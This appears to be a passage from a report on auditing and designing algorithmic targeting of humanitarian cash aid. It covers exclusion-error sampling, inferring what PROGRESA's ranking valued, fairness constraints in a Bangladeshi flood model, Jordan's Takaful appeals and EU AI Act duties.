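A poor family in the areas without data has only a 5% chance of getting aid, even though the overall exclusion error of 29% is lower than that of the proxy means tests in Indonesia, Togo or Bangladesh. If the auditors skipped those areas, they would report an even lower error of 18%.

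The overall rate is also a poor guide to what to fix. If a better model cut the error in well-covered areas from 15% to 10%, the programme would reach 1,000 more poor families. Reaching 1,000 more in the areas without data would lower the overall rate by the same amount, and would cut the error there from 95% to 70%. If the objective contains only the overall rate, the two improvements count equally, so the agency will choose the cheaper one, which is usually refining the model.

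The auditors therefore need to sample the whole population and report the exclusion error separately for each level of coverage. They can't draw the sample from the registry, but they could use recent satellite images of buildings, with separate lists for camps and nomadic groups, as long as every household has a known chance of selection. Interviewing 400 households in each of the three kinds of area would cost about $15,600, at $13 per household. The margin of error would be about 7 percentage points in areas with good or partial coverage and 2 points in areas with no data. Both margins would be somewhat larger if interviewers visit clusters of neighbours.

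Because this sample deliberately over-represents the small groups, the analyst has to weight the answers. Each interview represents 200 households in a well-covered area and 12.5 in an area without data. Without the weights, the estimated overall exclusion error would be 63% instead of 29%.

Aid raises consumption, so if interviewers arrive after the payments, some poor recipients will no longer look poor. They drop out of the count of poor people, and the exclusion error comes out too high. Interviewing people between selection and payment avoids this. Interviewers should measure consumption or food directly instead of reusing the programme's own score, and they shouldn't know who was selected. The evaluation should also report how far below the poverty line the missed families are.

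Sometimes auditors can't enter the unmeasured areas either. The agency still knows from its payment records that it paid 200 households there. If those are the only poor households in these areas, the overall exclusion error is 18%, and if all 5,000 households there are poor, it is 31%. The error within the unmeasured areas has a much wider range, from 0 to 96%. The audit should print that range in its own row, because without that row the 18% would look like a finding about everyone.

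### Working out what an allocation values

An audit can show who missed out. It is harder to see what the system was, in effect, trying to achieve. Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2025), in *What Do Policies Value?*, work backwards from a programme's ranking to the people and outcomes it implicitly favours. (An earlier draft of the study was *(Machine) Learning What Policies Value*.)

A programme may rank one family above another because the first family would gain more or because the programme gives that family's gains more weight. Suppose a programme pays family A before family B. If the money would raise A's welfare by 30 points and B's by 10, the ranking is consistent with valuing both families' gains equally. If A would gain 10 points and B would gain 30, the programme must be giving A's gains at least three times as much weight as B's.

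The method first uses a randomised trial to estimate how much each kind of household gains. It then assumes that the ranking reflects this value, plus some random error:

Value of paying a household = w × (b₁ × gain in consumption + b₂ × gain in health + b₃ × gain in schooling + a)

Here w is the weight on that kind of household, the b's are the weights on each outcome, and a is the value of paying the household whatever happens afterwards. Software searches for the weights that make the actual ranking most likely. Separating w from the b's requires household characteristics that affect how much a household gains but that the programme had no reason to favour. Otherwise household weights alone could explain any ranking. The detailed mix of ages and sexes in each home served this purpose.

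They applied this to PROGRESA, a Mexican programme that began in 1997 and paid poor families about $20 a month. The programme ranked households with a proxy means test. Officials had chosen at random which villages joined first, which provided trial data. The table shows the estimated weights as percentages. Its last column comes from a 2023 survey of 429 Mexican residents.

| How much more or less a household counts if, other things equal, | 1999 score | 2003 score | Residents |
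|---|---|---|---|
| it is indigenous | 16% less | 6% more | 7% more |
| it has half the income | 14% more | 5% more | 5% more |
| it has one more member | 11% more | 9% more | 2% more |
| its head finished middle school | 52% less | 34% less | 6% less |

Judging by the ranking alone, the 1999 score seemed to give an indigenous household about 1.8 times the weight of a similar non-indigenous one. But indigenous households gained much more from the money, and once Björkegren and colleagues allowed for that, the extra weight disappeared. Their estimate of it was negative when they measured consumption in logarithms but slightly positive in pesos, so its sign is uncertain. The safer conclusion is that larger gains account for most of the priority that indigenous households received.

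The programme's policy documents stressed the health and education of poor children, but these outcomes account for less than 1% of the value implied by the ranking. About 45% comes from consumption and 55% from handing over the money itself.

This doesn't prove that the government cared little about schooling. Parents decide how to spend the money, so the weight on schooling reflects only how far the programme's view differs from theirs. The transfers also barely changed the average number of school days missed. And the analysis leaves out PROGRESA's requirement that families send children to school and to the doctor. A programme can pursue schooling through such conditions without using it to choose recipients.

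The method is more useful for exposing conflicts between goals. A ranking designed only to improve schooling would have cut the school days each child missed from 0.169 to 0.146 a month but favoured richer households. One designed only to raise consumption would have put poorer and indigenous households first. "Reduce poverty and improve education" is therefore an incomplete objective until someone specifies how much of one to give up for the other.

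An agency making this comparison should write down the weights its goal implies before it sees the estimates. Halving a household's consumption and income makes an extra dollar count about 2.3 times as much in the 1999 score (a factor of two comes from the logarithm and the rest from the weight on income), compared with eight times as much in Hanna and Olken's welfare formula. A ministry that said it was following Hanna and Olken would have to explain this difference, although the score also favoured poor families indirectly, through household size and education.

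Few humanitarian programmes have a trial, and the method covers only households that the system ranked. Where there is no trial or no ranking, the audit provides a cruder check. In the example, the programme selected 85% of poor families in well-covered areas and 5% in areas without data. If both groups would gain equally, the programme gives the first group 17 times the chance of selection for the same need. Probably nobody intended this. Björkegren and colleagues point out that the values implied by a policy can differ from those of its writers if the writers were mistaken about its effects.

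### When treating districts equally works against need

A designer who finds a gap like this may add a fairness constraint, a rule that forces some quantity to be equal across groups. The separate urban and rural cut-offs tested on satellite maps were one example. The constraint's effect depends on which quantity it makes equal.

Yesmin and Akter (2025), in *Toward Equitable Recovery*, built a constrained model to rank areas for aid after the 2022 floods in Bangladesh, which affected 7.2 million people. One neural network predicts the damage in each upazila, or sub-district. A second network predicts the district from the first one's internal features. Training penalises the first network when the second predicts well, so the first learns to discard whatever distinguishes one district from another. The largest gap between any two districts' average predictions fell from $6.54 million to $3.82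 million per upazila, while R² fell only from 0.811 to 0.784.

Yesmin and Akter count the smaller gap as an improvement in fairness, but it is one only if the original gap was a mistake. Suppose a model makes identical predictions for two districts.

| | True damage | Recorded damage | Prediction after equalising |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remote district, under-recorded | $10 million | $5 million | $7.5 million |
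| District near the capital | $10 million | $10 million | $7.5 million |
| Remote district, harder hit | $14 million | $14 million | $9 million |
| District near the capital | $4 million | $4 million | $9 million |

In the top pair, assessors missed half the damage in the remote district, and equalising corrects the bias. In the bottom pair, the records are right, and equalising takes aid away from the district that needs it more. Both pairs get the same perfect fairness score, so the only way to distinguish them is to take new measurements in the remote district.

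The Bangladeshi floods look more like the bottom pair. In Sunamganj, the worst-hit district, 94% of the land was under water, and damage came to $159.6 million, 39% of the national total. A good model should predict large differences between districts like these.

Yesmin and Akter also compare the size of the prediction errors, which is a better test. In the Haor wetlands, where flooding was worst, the average error fell from $3.50 million to $2.89 million. Elsewhere it rose from $2.12 million to the same $2.89 million, so the gap closed partly because predictions outside the Haor got worse. The average error also doesn't distinguish overestimates from underestimates. A district whose damage is overestimated by $3 million gets extra aid, while one whose damage is underestimated by the same amount may get none.

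The government's assessment gives damage by district, but the model uses 87 upazilas, and the paper doesn't explain how the researchers divided the totals. The average damage they report, $8.14 million per upazila, implies a total of $708 million, but the official total is $405.5 million. They tested the model on just 17 upazilas from 11 districts, so a typical district average is based on one or two upazilas. Their results table still lists an error gap of $0.67 million between the wetlands and elsewhere, which can't be right if both errors are $2.89 million. The ranking is now part of a free software package, which Yesmin (2026) describes in *FairHealth*. *FairHealth* repeats the example of a Sunamganj upazila that rose from 14th to 6th place, but lists the whole district's damage as that upazila's instead of the $14.2 million in the original paper.

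Even with clean data, the model would have trouble serving its stated purpose of ranking places by "genuine need rather than historical allocation patterns". The data contain no record of past aid, so the study could not test whether the model corrects an unfair allocation. The model predicts damage in dollars, which tends to be higher where people own more. Its inputs include damaged roads and wells, so it can't produce an estimate for a place until someone has assessed the damage there. The final ranking does give a 40% weight to a vulnerability score that includes poverty.

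A constraint closer to the principle of impartiality would equalise the chance of selection among people in equal need. In the audit example, this would mean lowering the 95% exclusion error in areas without data until families there had the same chance of selection as equally poor families elsewhere. If the families there are poorer, their exclusion error should end up lower than everyone else's. The designer needs ground truth from every group to apply this rule, which makes it much more demanding than requiring equal predictions.

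Another option is to give each group a fixed share of the budget, as with a reserve for unmeasured places. *The Paradox of Prioritization in Public Sector Algorithms* (Moon and Guha, 2026) compares fixed shares with strict ranking, in which officials serve one category in full before the next gets anything. It uses figures from homeless shelters in a large North American city, where refugees are more likely than other shelter users to be in families. If the city puts families first and can house only 5% of the people in shelters, 5.5% of refugees get housing, compared with 4.4% of everyone else, which makes a refugee's chances 26% higher. Giving families 70% of the places and single adults 30% reduces that advantage to 13%.

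Moon and Guha show that under strict ranking this relative gap can become very large as money runs out, even while the gap in percentage points stays small. The same problem arises in humanitarian audits. If a programme reaches 5% of poor families in well-covered areas and 1% elsewhere, the exclusion errors are 95% and 99%, which look almost the same even though a poor family in a well-covered area is five times as likely to be reached. Auditors of programmes with small budgets should report the share of poor people reached in each group as well as the exclusion error.

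With fixed shares, some people get help while others in greater need are still waiting, a drawback that the shelter example doesn't measure. Like aid by lottery, fixed shares are easier to defend where the agency can't rank people by need.

### Appeals in Jordan's Takaful programme

Appeals are supposed to catch mistakes a formula makes about individual families. The best-documented case is Takaful, a cash programme run by Jordan's National Aid Fund with World Bank support. The fund checks which households meet basic conditions, then ranks those that do using 57 indicators, such as housing, livestock, cars and electricity use. In the first half of 2022, more than 400,000 households applied for 120,000 places.

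Human Rights Watch's *Automated Neglect* (2023) is based on 70 interviews, mostly with applicants, and on questions to the fund and the World Bank. The interviews weren't a random sample, so they can't be used to estimate exclusion error, but they show how errors arise. The application form wouldn't accept expenses far above a family's income, although many families were living on loans. Ten applicants said they had changed their figures so that the form would go through. The fund replied that expenses could exceed income by about 20%, and that it set the limit because many people had declared high expenses and no income.

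The fund received about 100,000 appeals between January and October 2022. It had assigned 107 employees to the whole programme, so each would have had more than 900 appeals to handle even with no other work. In a 2020 survey, 75% of applicants didn't know they could complain about registration. The fund reported a response rate of 98%, but that figure doesn't show how many appeals it reviewed. One woman who appealed received a confirmation of the original decision with no reason given.

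The fund refused to publish the full list of indicators and their weights, but people gamed the formula anyway. One activist had six or seven of his neighbours' cars registered in his name, because people guessed that owning a car counted against them. The secrecy also meant that rejected families couldn't tell which fact to dispute.

How much an appeal can achieve depends on why the family missed out.

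| Why a poor family gets nothing | What an appeal could do |
|---|---|
| The database still lists a car the family has sold | Correct the record and recalculate the score |
| The family owns an old car, but only to fetch water | Help only if staff may overrule the score |
| The children are not Jordanian, so the formula counts their mother as living alone | Nothing until the government changes the rule |
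| The family never applied | Nothing, because there is no decision to appeal |
| The budget ran out above the family's rank | Nothing unless the agency has kept places free |

The last two rows matter most for people in unmeasured areas. If a programme covers only certain districts, or picks people from an existing database, a family outside those districts or that database may never receive a rejection. An agency could treat "you have no record of us" as a valid complaint that leads to a visit, and let a clinic or local charity file one for a whole village. It would also have to reserve programme places for successful appeals. If one in ten of the Jordanian appeals had succeeded, the fund would have needed 10,000 places, or 8% of the total.

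Human review has the same limits. Staff who review a ranked list can move families up or down, but can't add a family that isn't on it. Takaful's home visits corrected some records but also brought in the visitors' own ideas about poverty. One couple said the interviewer on a video visit asked them to show "something messy". It would help to give reviewers a random sample of rejected families and some families from outside the database, and to record how often the reviewers change the result.

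Appeals can't replace a random audit, because the number of appeals is a poor measure of how many errors a programme makes. A district that files no appeals may be well served, or it may have no phone signal.

Human Rights Watch wants Jordan to replace the formula with universal benefits for children, disabled people and the elderly, at a cost of less than 1% of GDP in the first year and slightly over 2% by 2035. Until then, it wants yearly audits, with the exclusion error made public. The World Bank defended Takaful as one of the most redistributive and cost-effective programmes in Jordan, and said it expected to release an evaluation of the formula in July 2023.

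The fund's monthly payments reached 220,000 households in 2023, up from 97,000 in 2018, according to the World Bank. But 97,000 plus Takaful's 120,000 is 217,000, so most of this growth had probably happened before Human Rights Watch published its findings. A new national social registry was due by the end of 2025, and then by June 2026, according to Ammon News' *World Bank disburses $111mln to Jordan's Social Protection Program*. A more complete registry could help families missing from the current one, but it would not help the women whose children the formula ignores unless the rule changes too.

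### Legal duties under the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act makes some of these checks compulsory for high-risk systems. These include AI that public authorities, or others acting for them, use to decide whether people are eligible for essential public benefits and services, or to grant, reduce, withdraw or reclaim them. They also include systems that set priorities for ambulances and other emergency responders. Developers must manage risks, keep records and make human oversight possible. Public bodies must assess a system's effect on people's rights before using it, and people affected by a decision can ask for an explanation of the system's part in it.

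These duties were due to begin in August 2026, but an amendment that came into force in July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026).

Much humanitarian work may fall outside the rules. A charity that chooses recipients for its own programme is neither a public authority nor acting for one, though it could be covered if it ran the programme for a government. A model that ranks districts doesn't assess any individual's eligibility. The Act also generally doesn't apply to a ministry in Jordan or Togo that runs its own system at home.

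Where the Act does apply, training and test data must be sufficiently representative for the system's intended purpose. This is the duty that bears most directly on unmeasured people, and what it requires depends largely on how the developer describes that purpose. Data on registered applicants may be enough if the purpose is "to rank registered applicants", but a developer whose stated purpose is "to find the poorest households in the country" has to account for the households that no one has registered.
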